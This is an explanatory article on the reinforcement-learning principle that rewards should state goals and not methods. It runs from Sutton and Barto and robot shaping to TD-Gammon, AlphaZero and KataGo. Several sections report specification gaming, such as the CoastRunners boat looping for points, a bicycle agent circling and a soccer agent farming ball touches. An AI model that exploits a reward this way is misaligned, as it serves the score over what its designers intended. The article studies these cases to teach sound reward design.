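# The principle that rewards should state what to achieve, not how to achieve it

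## What the maxim says and where it comes from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number, and the task's designer decides what earns it. The field's standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (first edition 1998, second edition 2018), advises designers to use the reward to express what the program should achieve and to put knowledge of how to achieve it elsewhere in the system.

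Designers often break this rule, sometimes deliberately, because a program rewarded only for finishing a task may take a very long time to finish it even once. In the 1990s, some roboticists argued for putting as much knowledge into the reward as possible.

### The basic terms

Suppose a robot has to find its way out of a maze. The learning program is the *agent*. Everything the agent cannot change at will is its *environment*, including the maze and the robot's own motors. At each time step, the agent observes a *state* (here, the cell the robot occupies), chooses an *action* (a move to a neighbouring cell) and receives a *reward*. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. In his survey article *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto writes the policy as π(s, a), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.

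Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It adjusts the policy to raise the expected *return*, the sum of all later rewards, usually with distant ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at time t, and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, later rewards count almost as much as early ones. In a task that always ends, such as a game, γ can equal 1.

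Suppose the robot receives +1 on reaching the exit and 0 at every other step, with γ = 0.9. From a cell three moves away, the direct route brings rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so the return is 0.9² = 0.81. A route two moves longer returns 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. For the direct route, the values are 1 in the cell beside the exit, 0.9 in the cell before it and 0.81 in the one before that. An agent with these values can reach the exit without a map by moving to the neighbouring cell with the highest value at every step. The information about how to get out is all in the values, since the reward specifies only the goal.

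Barto also points out that a reward evaluates the action the agent took but does not identify the best action or tell the agent how to change. In supervised learning, by contrast, a teacher supplies the right answer for each training example. Rewards are therefore not designed to carry advice. If a designer puts advice into the reward, the agent receives it as one more thing to maximize and cannot treat it as a suggestion to set aside later.

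### The passage in the textbook

The advice appears in section 3.2 of the 2018 edition, "Goals and Rewards". Sutton and Barto note that the agent always learns to maximize its reward, so a designer who wants something done must choose rewards that the agent can maximize only by doing it. They conclude that the reward is "not the place" to convey a designer's knowledge of how to do the task.

In their chess example, the agent should receive reward for winning, but not for taking the opponent's pieces or controlling the centre of the board. If such subgoals earned reward, the agent might find a way to achieve them without winning, for instance by taking pieces even when that loses the game. They conclude that the designer uses the reward to tell the agent "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved".

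The chess knowledge in this example is perfectly good. A player who is a rook ahead usually wins. The trouble lies in "usually", because a reward for captures pays out in every position, including those where the capture loses, and a learner that maximizes reward has every incentive to seek those positions out. (In some tasks it can even collect the same subgoal reward again and again.)

A footnote gives better places for prior knowledge: the initial policy, the initial value function, or influences on these. For example, a designer can start the agent off with a value function that rates positions with an extra rook highly. That rating is a guess about who will win, and the agent will correct it wherever it is wrong as it plays more games. But a reward for taking the rook is part of what the agent is trying to get, so no amount of experience can show it to be mistaken.

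The 1998 edition already contains the rule, the chess example and the closing sentence, in almost the same words. Its footnote also names the same places to put prior knowledge, and it cites three works from 1992 to 1996 that the later edition leaves out. One is by Richard Maclin and Jude Shavlik. Its journal version, *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (1996), lets an observer watch the learner and make suggestions at any time, written as instructions in a simple programming language. In another, by Long-Ji Lin, the learner replays sequences of actions from a teacher. So the first edition did not recommend that agents start from nothing. Maclin and Shavlik wanted to reduce the number of training episodes, as do people who put guidance into the reward.

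The changes between the editions are in the text around the rule. In the 1998 edition, the maze robot's reward was "often" zero until it escaped and +1 when it did, with −1 per time step as a common alternative. The passage in the second edition, from 2018, keeps only the −1 reward. An exercise a few pages later uses the scheme with zero and +1, and its robot fails to improve. The second edition also adds a reference to a later section on reward design, which discusses rewards that come too rarely to learn from.

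### The reward hypothesis

The largest addition of 2018 is what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of" as maximizing the expected sum of a single number that an agent receives over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues credit the wording to Sutton and Michael Littman. The earliest source they cite for it is a 2004 text by Sutton, which makes the hypothesis newer than the maxim, at least in print.

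The maxim is advice about what to leave out of a reward, while the hypothesis is that any goal can be expressed by some reward. An engineer who believes the hypothesis can still break the maxim by adding a bonus for captured pieces, and one who doubts it can still follow the maxim whenever a goal can be expressed as a number. But the maxim depends on the hypothesis in one respect, because telling designers to put only the goal in the reward is useful only if a reward can express that goal.

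In their lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto ask whether a single number is an adequate notion of a goal and answer, "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". They then repeat the maxim, this time as a rule about goals. Bowling and colleagues set out conditions that goals must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold, and Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the hypothesis as a dogma in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*.

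### The opposite advice from robotics

While Sutton and Barto were writing the first edition, researchers who worked with physical robots were coming to a different view. A robot has noisy sensors and limited battery life, and it cannot run a million trials overnight. In *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning*, the roboticist Maja Mataric (1994) argued for rewards that embed knowledge of the task. Mataric (1996) restates the argument briefly in *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems*.

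She first argues that the reward already contains the knowledge. Users of reinforcement learning "hide it" there, she writes, usually in an ad hoc way, and it would be better to put it there systematically. She proposes rewarding each of a robot's goals separately instead of merging them into one, and adding *progress estimators*, functions that give positive or negative reward for measurable progress towards a particular goal. She compares them to the error signals of control engineering, which show how far off a machine is and in which direction.

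She says that progress estimators make the learner less sensitive to occasional errors and encourage it to explore without thrashing about. They also reduce lucky rewards. For example, a robot might be backing away from a neighbour when its task happens to succeed, and a reward for success alone would then strengthen the backing away. The textbook passage does not discuss this weakness of rewarding results.

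Mataric tested the idea on four wheeled robots that had to find pucks and bring them home. The robots learned when to switch between five ready-made behaviours (avoiding, dispersing, searching, homing and resting), based on the answers to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot was holding a puck, which gave sixteen possible situations. She compared her full scheme with separate goal rewards that lacked progress estimators, and with a standard learning algorithm that received reward only when a puck was dropped at home. The score was the percentage of the "correct policy" that the robots had learned, averaged over twenty trials. She concludes that noisy and inconsistent worlds require domain knowledge.

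Scoring a policy as correct requires someone to know the correct policy beforehand. The experiment can therefore show which reward most reliably leads robots to a known answer, but its score gives no credit for an answer the designer had not thought of. The freedom to find such answers is much of what a designer gives up by rewarding a method.

A later study of the same kind of task suggests that the need for guidance may be less general. *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging* (1999) compared three schemes for training robots: a performance reward based on each robot's own behaviour, a performance reward shared by the whole team, and "shaped reinforcement", which rewarded actions by a rule of thumb about the situation. The individual and shaped rewards gave statistically similar results, and both beat the shared reward. Some of the difficulty with rewarding results may therefore come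 from robots receiving credit for each other's work, though one foraging task is not enough to show how widely this applies.

In *Robot shaping*, Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti (1994) used reinforcement learning to train a robot towards a behaviour they had defined in advance. The word "shaping" comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who trained animals towards a chosen response by rewarding behaviour that approached it, as Shalizi notes in *Crawling Towards the Light*, a review of Dorigo and Colombetti's later book. *Incremental Robot Shaping*, by Urzelai, Floreano and colleagues including Dorigo and Colombetti, describes the program that gives the rewards as a high-level specification of the desired behaviour, which learning then translates into a working controller.

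This contradicts the maxim less than it seems to, although Sutton and Barto would leave behaviour to the agent. Urzelai and colleagues use "behaviour" to mean the interaction between a robot's body and its surroundings, and some of the behaviours they have in mind, such as avoiding obstacles, are results that a user might want for their own sake. They also warn that a trained robot can fail either because it did not learn what its trainers taught it or because it perfectly learned the wrong lesson. The chess agent that takes pieces and loses is an example of the second failure.

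### Telling an end from a means

Neither side supplied a way to decide whether a given term in a reward describes the goal or a route to it. A workable test is to suppose that the agent found a better way to the result, and ask whether the designer would still want the term in the reward. The term states an end if the designer would keep it, and a means if the designer would drop it. "Better" has to mean better by everything the designer cares about except the term itself, because otherwise every term would pass as an end.

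In the chess example, capturing pieces is a means, because the designer would drop the bonus for captures if an agent won more games by giving pieces away. Winning is the end, because no discovery about chess would lead the designer to drop the reward for it. Mataric's proposal includes both kinds of reward. Its progress estimators reward means, while its separate rewards for separate goals reward ends, provided the designer wants each goal, so the maxim allows them.

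Whether a reward states what to achieve or how to achieve it depends on what the designer wants, not on when the reward arrives. Sutton and Barto mention walking robots that receive a reward at each time step in proportion to their forward motion. If xₜ is the robot's position at time t and the reward is xₜ₊₁ − xₜ, the undiscounted sum over an episode is the final position minus the starting one, which is the distance covered. A designer who wants the robot to cover ground would keep this reward whatever gait the robot discovered, so the reward states the goal even though it arrives at every step. For a designer who wants the robot to reach a charger behind a wall, the same reward is a means, and a bad one if the robot has to step back first to get around the wall.

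The −1 per step in the maze specifies an end, because the book says its purpose is to make the agent escape as quickly as possible. It favours no particular route. In the exercise with the other scheme, escape earns +1 and there is no discounting, so every escape returns exactly 1, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand. Sutton and Barto ask the reader whether that designer has communicated what the robot is to achieve. If speed matters, the designer has left out part of the goal. Someone who cared only about getting the robot out undamaged would answer differently, and would drop the time penalty after seeing that a slower route caused fewer collisions.

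Example 3.2 in the book is harder to classify. A robot arm earns +1 for each object it picks up and puts in place, and at every time step it also receives a small negative reward that depends on how jerky its motion is. Sutton and Barto describe the task as learning movements that are "fast and smooth". Read literally, that description makes smoothness part of the goal, so the penalty specifies what to achieve.

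But people usually want a smooth arm for some further reason. If the reason is that jerky arms drop things, the +1 already covers it, since a dropped object earns no reward. The penalty then adds only the designer's theory of how to avoid dropping, and the designer would delete it if the arm learned an abrupt flick that placed more objects and dropped none. If the reason is wear on the joints, the penalty is still a means, but to something the +1 leaves out, so the designer would replace it only with a direct measure of wear. If staff work beside the arm and dislike sudden movements, the designer would keep the penalty in any case.

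All three workshops could use identical code, including the same penalty size, which determines how many placed objects the arm will give up for smoother motion. A designer who wants smoothness for its own sake chooses the size according to the trade they are willing to make. But if smoothness is only a means, the size is a guess about what helps, and a wrong guess makes the arm place fewer objects without any benefit.

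## How a reward for subgoals changes what is learned

Adding a reward for a subgoal carries three risks. The agent may earn more by collecting the added reward than by reaching the goal. It may learn the designer's method instead of a better one the designer never thought of. The designer may also be wrong about what helps, in which case further training only makes the agent better at something that doesn't help it reach the goal.

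### A bonus that outweighs the goal

Suppose an agent stands at a waypoint two steps from the goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The designer has also added a bonus b for entering the waypoint, to draw the agent towards the goal early in training. The agent can step out of the waypoint and back in, which takes two steps and earns b again. The discount factor is 0.95.

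Going straight to the goal brings rewards of 0 and then 1, a return of 0.95. Circling forever brings b at every second step:

0.95b + 0.95³b + 0.95⁵b + … = 0.95b / (1 − 0.95²) = 0.95b / 0.0975

Circling is the better policy when its value exceeds 0.95, which happens when b is greater than 0.0975. With b = 0.09, circling is worth about 0.877, so the best policy is to go to the goal. With b = 0.10, circling is worth about 0.974, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

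The threshold is the value the agent loses by delaying the goal. One lap earns b and postpones the goal by two steps, which multiplies the goal's worth by 0.9025, a loss of 0.0975. After a lap, the agent is back where it started and faces the same choice, so if one lap is worth the delay, the next one is too. The agent therefore has no reason to take a few laps and then finish, and raising the bonus by a hundredth across the threshold switches the best policy from always finishing to never finishing.

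The threshold drops as the agent gives more weight to the future. At a discount factor of 0.99 it is about 0.02, and with no discounting any positive bonus is enough to keep the agent doing laps, since the bonuses add up without limit. The threshold also drops as the goal gets farther from the waypoint. With a discount factor of 0.95 and the goal ten steps away, a bonus of 0.065 would be enough. This is a problem because designers most want a bonus when the goal is distant.

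A better learning algorithm does not help here, since the loop is the best policy for the reward as written. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) warn in *Specification gaming* that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a weaker algorithm would miss it and stay closer to what the designer wanted. In this example, an agent that learns badly might reach the goal because it never discovers that it can re-enter the waypoint.

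### Better methods and false beliefs

A designer who sees an agent going in circles knows that something is wrong. If a bonus instead steers the agent away from a better method, the problem is much harder to notice because the agent still reaches the goal.

Suppose the designer knows a six-step route to the goal that enters the waypoint on the third step, but has never noticed a four-step shortcut that misses the waypoint. This time the agent can collect the bonus only once, so circling earns nothing. Without a bonus, the known route is worth 0.95⁵, or about 0.774, and the shortcut 0.95³, or about 0.857. A bonus of 0.10 adds about 0.090 to the known route, bringing it to 0.864 and making it the best policy. The trained agent then takes the six-step route every time, as the designer expected, so nobody discovers the shortcut.

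With b = 0.09, the shortcut scores only slightly higher than the longer route, 0.857 to 0.855. An agent that finds the bonus early in training may still settle on the longer route, because it has little to gain by looking further.

A bonus based on a false belief causes a different problem, because experience can't correct it. Suppose the designer rewards the waypoint because it is beside a door that leads to the goal, but the door is locked and the way round takes twenty steps. If the designer had instead put the belief into the agent's starting value function, as an estimate of 0.95 for the waypoint, experience would have lowered the estimate to 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.38. The bonus stays at b however many times the agent walks up to the locked door.

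The designer can change the reward, and some methods do this systematically. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) describes a scheme in which an expert keeps adjusting the rewards to suit the learner's current policy. But in the teaching approach this scheme builds on, the expert already has the best policy and its value function. Such an expert may speed up learning in a task someone has solved, but the approach does little to help a designer who has missed a shortcut or does not know about a locked door.

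### The bicycle, the soccer player and the boat

The best-known early case involves a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train an agent to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. The two tasks are hard to learn together because an agent that keeps falling over seldom reaches the goal. In one version, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

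The arithmetic is similar to that of the waypoint. A lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius brings the bicycle about 40 metres closer to a distant goal, then takes it 40 metres away again. If the reward is proportional to the distance gained, with no penalty for moving away, the agent is rewarded for 40 metres of progress on every lap. Circling may also be safer than turning towards the goal, if the turn risks a fall. If the agent had lost as much reward for moving away as it gained for moving closer, a lap would have earned nothing before discounting. A general form of this correction leaves the best policy unchanged. Randløv and Alstrøm report that they eventually solved the combined task, so the circling is evidence against one particular reward and does not show that guidance could not work.

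A reward can have several terms and still follow the principle. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained CycleRL, a controller for autonomous bicycles, with a reward that combined terms for keeping balance, holding a target speed and steering. Someone who wants a bicycle that stays up and follows commands would keep all of those terms whatever technique the controller discovered, so most of them describe the desired result. In the 1998 task, the desired result was to reach a place, and heading towards it was only a way of getting there.

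In the second case, reported by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell in 1999, a soccer-playing agent rewarded for touching the ball learned to keep touching it, although the aim was to score goals. The designers were right that a team needs the ball to score, but each touch earned another reward, and these rewards could add up to more than the reward for a goal.

In the third case, the subgoal reward was set by the game rather than by the designers of the learning system. CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the score does not directly reward progress around it. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that they had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games. The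 trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the course. On average it scored 20 per cent higher than human players.

OpenAI adds that the agent scored more this way than it could have by completing the course normally. So the agent was not stuck on a low-scoring strategy that longer training might have fixed.

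Clark and Amodei wanted a boat that finished races. They would not have minded if a faster boat had missed every target, so for their purpose the targets were a means. Krakovna and colleagues likewise describe the points for targets as a shaping reward, one given on the way to a result to make learning easier. For someone who only wanted to know whether an algorithm could get a high score, the score was the outcome and the agent did well. Krakovna and colleagues make the same allowance for research that uses games to compare algorithms, where it does not matter if the agent exploits a loophole. The case also shows that a designer can break the principle without adding any subgoals, by accepting a ready-made score that contains someone else's.

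All three designs broke the maxim by rewarding agents for moving toward the goal, touching the ball or hitting targets. In each case the agent did more of what earned the reward and neglected the intended result, which supports Sutton and Barto's advice. An agent rewarded only for the result can also find a way to cheat if the designer describes that result badly, but none of these three cases is an example of that.

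These cases are weak evidence about how often subgoal rewards fail. People write up a burning boat because it is funny and instructive, but nobody publishes a list of the bonuses that caused no trouble. In all of these cases, the agent can collect the same reward again and again. None shows an agent that missed a better method because of a bonus. To detect that loss, someone would have to train another agent without the bonus and find that it did better, which takes a lot of effort when the robot already seems to work.

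### When a subgoal reward does no harm

A subgoal reward is harmless if it is small, the agent can collect it only once, and every good path to the goal passes through the subgoal. An example is a small reward for picking up a key that opens the only door to the goal. The agent cannot pick up a key it is already holding, so it cannot collect the reward repeatedly, and it cannot reach the goal without the key.

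If the task does not ensure that a waypoint gives its bonus only once, the designer has to program that limit, and the agent must be able to tell whether it has already received the bonus. Otherwise the same waypoint gives different rewards on different visits for no reason the agent can observe.

The size of the bonus still matters when every path leads through the subgoal, because discounting makes the bonus worth more the earlier the agent reaches it. For example, if the subgoal is a gate, a fast approach might enter it on step 2 but facing the wrong way, and so reach the goal only on step 8. A slower approach might enter on step 4 facing the right way and reach the goal on step 7. At a discount factor of 0.95, the slower approach is better as long as the bonus for the gate is below about 0.40. With a larger bonus, the agent does better by taking the fast approach, even though it reaches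 the goal a step later. With no discounting and no time penalty, the bonus would add the same amount to every successful path and could not change their ranking.

A soccer team evolved for the 1998 RoboCup simulator competition shows how limits on subgoal rewards can work in practice. In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller (1999) used genetic programming, which breeds programs by keeping and recombining those with the best fitness scores. Fitness serves as the reward, except that lower is better. Rather than rely on wins or goals alone, they also scored players for getting near the ball, kicking it and keeping it out of their own half.

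Andre and Teller scaled these scores so that each item on the list outweighed all the earlier ones combined, with winning last. The score for kicking ran from 0 to 1 and was multiplied by 0.01, so constant kicking could improve a team's fitness by at most 0.01. A goal was worth about one point, and a win was worth 20 points more than a draw. They stress that once a team had learned to score against an opponent, the subgoals had no appreciable effect. The subgoals still helped the early programs, because a difference of a hundredth of a point is enough to rank teams that cannot score at all.

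The team finished in the middle of the field, with one win, one loss and one draw. It used an offside trap to draw with the team that won its group. The trap had evolved in practice games against the 1997 champions. Andre and Teller call this a non-human style of play and note that players' positions did not tend to evolve the way people enforce them. A large, permanent reward for keeping to conventional positions might have prevented the trap from evolving, though a single draw is not enough evidence to establish that.

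Setting the scale is harder when many terms contribute to the reward continuously. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared ordinary shaping terms on a humanoid robot with terms in the form that leaves the best policy unchanged. The terms in that form sped up learning only marginally, but they were much more robust to changes in scale. The size of ordinary terms therefore needs more care, partly because a safe size is hard to calculate. In the waypoint example, a designer can calculate the threshold of 0.0975 because there are only two sensible policies and the designer knows both. Nobody can list the policies for a humanoid robot, so designers usually have to find a safe size by trial and error.

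The hardest condition to satisfy is that every good path must pass through the subgoal, because it must hold for every good method, including those nobody has found. The designer can prove it from the rules of the task for a locked door with one key, but it is false for captures in chess.

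## Backgammon, chess and Go learned from wins and losses alone

A program can learn chess without any reward for captures. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, received a reward only at the end of each game, and it beat one of the strongest chess programs. TD-Gammon had learned backgammon in much the same way in the early 1990s. Both programs had to learn from results how much a chess piece or a backgammon blockade is worth. They stored these estimates in their value functions, where later games could correct them.

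### How the end of a game teaches the moves before it

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers around a track in opposite directions. A player can hit an opponent's checker that stands alone and send it back to the start, but two checkers on the same space stop the opponent from landing there. A game between competent players lasts 50 to 60 moves, and the reward comes after the last one, so the learner has to work out which moves led to the win or loss.

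TD-Gammon does this by *temporal-difference learning*, which corrects each prediction by comparing it with the next one. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes the procedure:

1. A neural network with random weights takes a board position as input and estimates the result, Y. In the simplest version, Y is the probability that White wins.
2. After each dice roll, the program estimates Y for every position it could legally move to, and picks the best one for the side whose turn it is. The same network plays both sides.
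3. After each move, the program compares the new estimate with the previous one, and adjusts the weights to bring the earlier estimate closer to the later one.
4. When the game ends, the actual result takes the place of the next estimate.

The rule for changing the weights w is:

wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) (∇Yₜ + λ∇Yₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Yₜ₋₂ + …)

Here α is a small number that sets the speed of learning, and ∇Yₜ is the change in the weights that would raise the estimate for position t most steeply. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly an error also corrects earlier estimates.

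If White's estimated chance of winning drops from 0.70 to 0.45 in one move, the error is −0.25, and the program lowers its estimate for the position before the drop. With λ = 0.7, the correction is 70 per cent as strong one position further back and about 3 per cent as strong ten positions further back. The final result therefore has almost no direct effect on the opening. Its effect reaches the opening over many games, as the program uses results to correct its estimates for late positions and uses those estimates to correct the ones for earlier positions.

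These changes in the estimate give the learner feedback at every move, as Mataric's progress estimators did for her robots. But nobody has to define progress beforehand, and the results of later games correct errors in the estimates.

### TD-Gammon's results

At first the network's input was only the number of checkers at each location. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro (1992) reports that his best network of this kind trained for 200,000 games, which took two weeks on a workstation. It won 66.2 per cent of its games against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program, while untrained networks won about 1 per cent.

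A network with the same inputs, trained to copy an expert's choices in more than 15,000 positions, won only 59.4 per cent of its games against Gammontool. The self-taught network also beat it head to head, winning 55 per cent of 10,000 games. It broke even against Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. The Gammontool figures somewhat overstate the self-taught network's strength, because Gammontool's own algorithm played for both sides once the players' checkers had passed each other, and the network was weak in that phase.

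Unlike the backgammon network, Arthur Samuel's 1950s checkers program had a fixed intermediate goal, an advantage in material. Tesauro notes that Samuel found this necessary.

Tesauro then added the hand-made inputs from Neurogammon, which encoded expert concepts. The result was TD-Gammon 1.0, and he tested it and its successors against some of the world's best players:

| Version | Training games | Opponents | Result |
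|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300,000 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis | Lost by 13 points over 51 games |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | Top players at the 1992 World Cup | Lost by 7 points over 38 games |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | Robertie | Lost by 1 point over 40 games |
| 3.0 | 1,500,000 | Neil Kazaros | Won by 6 points over 20 games |

A few dozen games of backgammon are a small sample because the dice add luck, but the experts' analysis of individual moves supported the match results. Robertie judged TD-Gammon 2.1 to be extremely close in strength to the best human players.

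The abstract of *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* (Tesauro, 1994) reports that the network reached a strong intermediate level from the raw board and a strong master level with the hand-made inputs. The inputs don't account for the whole difference, because versions 2.0 and 2.1 also had more training and looked further ahead before moving. Version 1.0, which had the inputs without the deeper search, lost about a quarter of a point per game, and Robertie rated it an advanced player with a decent chance in regional tournaments.

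Even so, the inputs clearly helped, without changing the goal. For example, an input might measure the strength of a blockade, but the network gets no reward for building one. It learns from the results of games how much blockades matter, and can give the input little weight if they matter less than experts believe. Even the "raw" board reflected some knowledge of backgammon, since it used separate inputs for one, two and three checkers on a point, and a checker can be hit only when it is alone on a point.

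Learning from results also led the program to choose different moves from experts. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which means moving one checker from the 6 point to the 5 point, where it might be hit but could become part of a strong position. TD-Gammon rated splitting the two back checkers higher. Robertie published TD-Gammon's analysis in 1992, and some top players tried the split and won tournaments. By 1995, according to Tesauro, slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play.

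The earlier network, with no hand-made inputs, already chose splitting over slotting. In 1990, a designer who asked experts for a useful subgoal might well have rewarded slotting, and that reward would have kept steering the program toward the inferior move.

### How much of the success was due to backgammon

Tesauro thought backgammon suited his method. The dice lead the learner into a wide range of positions, whereas a program playing itself at chess might repeat similar games and never test its mistakes. Backgammon games also end even when both sides move at random, though such games can take thousands of moves. A small change in the position usually changes the chance of winning only slightly, which makes the value function easier for a network to learn.

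In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) argued that TD-Gammon succeeded mainly because of the game itself and because it learned against an equal, and that temporal-difference learning was not essential. To test this, they replaced temporal-difference learning with about the simplest method available. A "champion" network played a few games against a copy of itself with small random changes. If the copy won enough of them, they moved the champion's weights 5 per cent of the way towards the copy's.

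After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40 per cent of its games against PUBEVAL, a fairly good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Their best networks reached about 45 per cent. They considered this similar to Tesauro's 1992 result but acknowledged that his own comparison led him to a somewhat different view.

Pollack and Blair also measured how often the lead can change. While the two sides' checkers could still hit each other, a player's chance of winning usually stayed between about 15 and 85 per cent, so almost every move could still affect the result. In a game where an early blunder decides the result, the learner learns little from the moves that follow.

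Their champion learned only from wins and losses, so the experiment is further evidence that such rewards are enough in backgammon. But it weakens the case that they would be enough in other tasks, since a method this crude would fail at most of them.

Results in other board games seemed to confirm that doubt. *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences* (Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, 2000) described several attempts to repeat TD-Gammon's success in Othello, Go and chess as disappointing. Tesauro mentions an Othello program that convincingly beat a fairly strong conventional one, but none of these programs came close to the best human players, as TD-Gammon had.

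Baxter and his colleagues had more success with their chess program KnightCap. Its rating rose from 1650 to 2150, about master level, in 308 games on an internet server. Its reward depended only on the result, but its evaluation function started with standard values for the pieces, and it played people and other programs. When it learned from 600 games against itself instead, it scored only 11 per cent against the version trained online. TD-Gammon had played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, so this result shows that self-play was slow for KnightCap, but not that it could never work in chess.

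### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program of championship strength, used a network that learned to predict the moves of strong human players from records of their games and then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one, a match that Plaat (2020) describes in *Learning to Play*.

AlphaGo Zero started with random play and used no human games. DeepMind reported in *Nature* in 2017 that after three days of training it beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. That margin overstates the benefit of leaving out human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. For a fairer comparison, DeepMind trained a network of the same design on human games. This network was better at predicting professional players' moves, but the self-taught player was beating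 it within 24 hours of training.

AlphaZero applied a more general form of the method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave the program the rules of each game and no advice on how to play it. Training repeats a loop:

1. A network takes a position and produces two outputs: p, a probability for each possible move, and v, the expected result on a scale from −1 to +1.
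2. Before each move, the program uses the network to search possible continuations. It favours moves that have a high probability, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has seldom tried. The result is a new set of move probabilities, π.
3. The program picks moves for both sides according to π until the game ends. The result, z, is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. The program adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss l, and the updated network guides the search in later games.

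l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes wrong forecasts of the result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player then lost, the penalty is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The second term brings the network's move probabilities closer to those from the search. If the network gave a move 10 per cent and the search raised it to 60 per cent, training raises the network's probability for that move. The third term discourages large weights, which helps prevent the network from fitting its training games too closely.

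The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone because it looks ahead. The network improves by copying the search, and a better network makes the next search more effective. The program produces its own advice on every move, and the results of the games keep that advice directed at winning.

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 world-champion program, after four hours of training. It overtook the shogi program Elmo in under two hours and, after eight hours, the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. These times are short because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. Generating four hours' worth of those games on one chip would take more than two years.

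In matches of 100 games at a minute per move, the fully trained AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It won 90 games against Elmo, drew 2 and lost 8, and it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish examined about 70 million. Silver and colleagues say AlphaZero made up for this difference by using its network to concentrate the search on the most promising moves.

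Stockfish judged positions by features people had designed, such as the values of pieces and the safety of the king. The match shows that a program could play better without them, but the two programs also used different search methods and hardware, so the result cannot show how much of the margin came from the learned evaluation.

### What KataGo gained from knowledge of Go

Human knowledge can still be useful, despite AlphaZero's success without it. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a program that also started from random play but learned more from each game. It surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Most of the improvement came from techniques not specific to Go, but some came from knowledge of the game.

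In Go, the winner is the player who controls more of the board at the end. KataGo's network learns to predict who will win, who will own each point and what the final score will be. If the program loses because it misjudged one corner, the result shows only that something was wrong, while the ownership prediction shows where the mistake was. In Wu's two-day test runs, a version without the ownership and score predictions needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. A version without the Go-specific inputs and two minor shortcuts for the end of the game needed about 1.55 times as much.

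These predictions supply much of the detail a designer might hope to get from subgoal rewards, with less risk. A reward for owning territory would encourage the program to take territory even when that lost the game. A prediction target only trains it to forecast ownership accurately, which adds no incentive to take territory.

KataGo also uses the score in a way that changes its aim. When it chooses moves, it gives some weight to the size of the win as well as to winning, which makes it more useful for analysing human games and for handicap play. Someone who cares only about winning would want that extra weight only if it helped KataGo win. Wu did not include a test run without the extra weight, so its effect on efficiency is unknown.

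### Why a reward for winning was enough

All of these programs could play a very large number of games quickly, because they had the rules and could simulate the game exactly. They needed many games because a single result carries little information. Tesauro estimated that his network had several thousand weights, each needing four to eight bits of precision, while a game supplied one bit, or two counting the double wins that backgammon allows. That suggests at least tens of thousands of games. A robot that needed one minute per attempt would have to work continuously for 139 days to match the 200,000 games his best early network played.

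The reward also matched the goal. The rules of backgammon, chess and Go define the winner exactly, so a program can't get the reward without winning. In CoastRunners, the score only roughly matched what the designers wanted.

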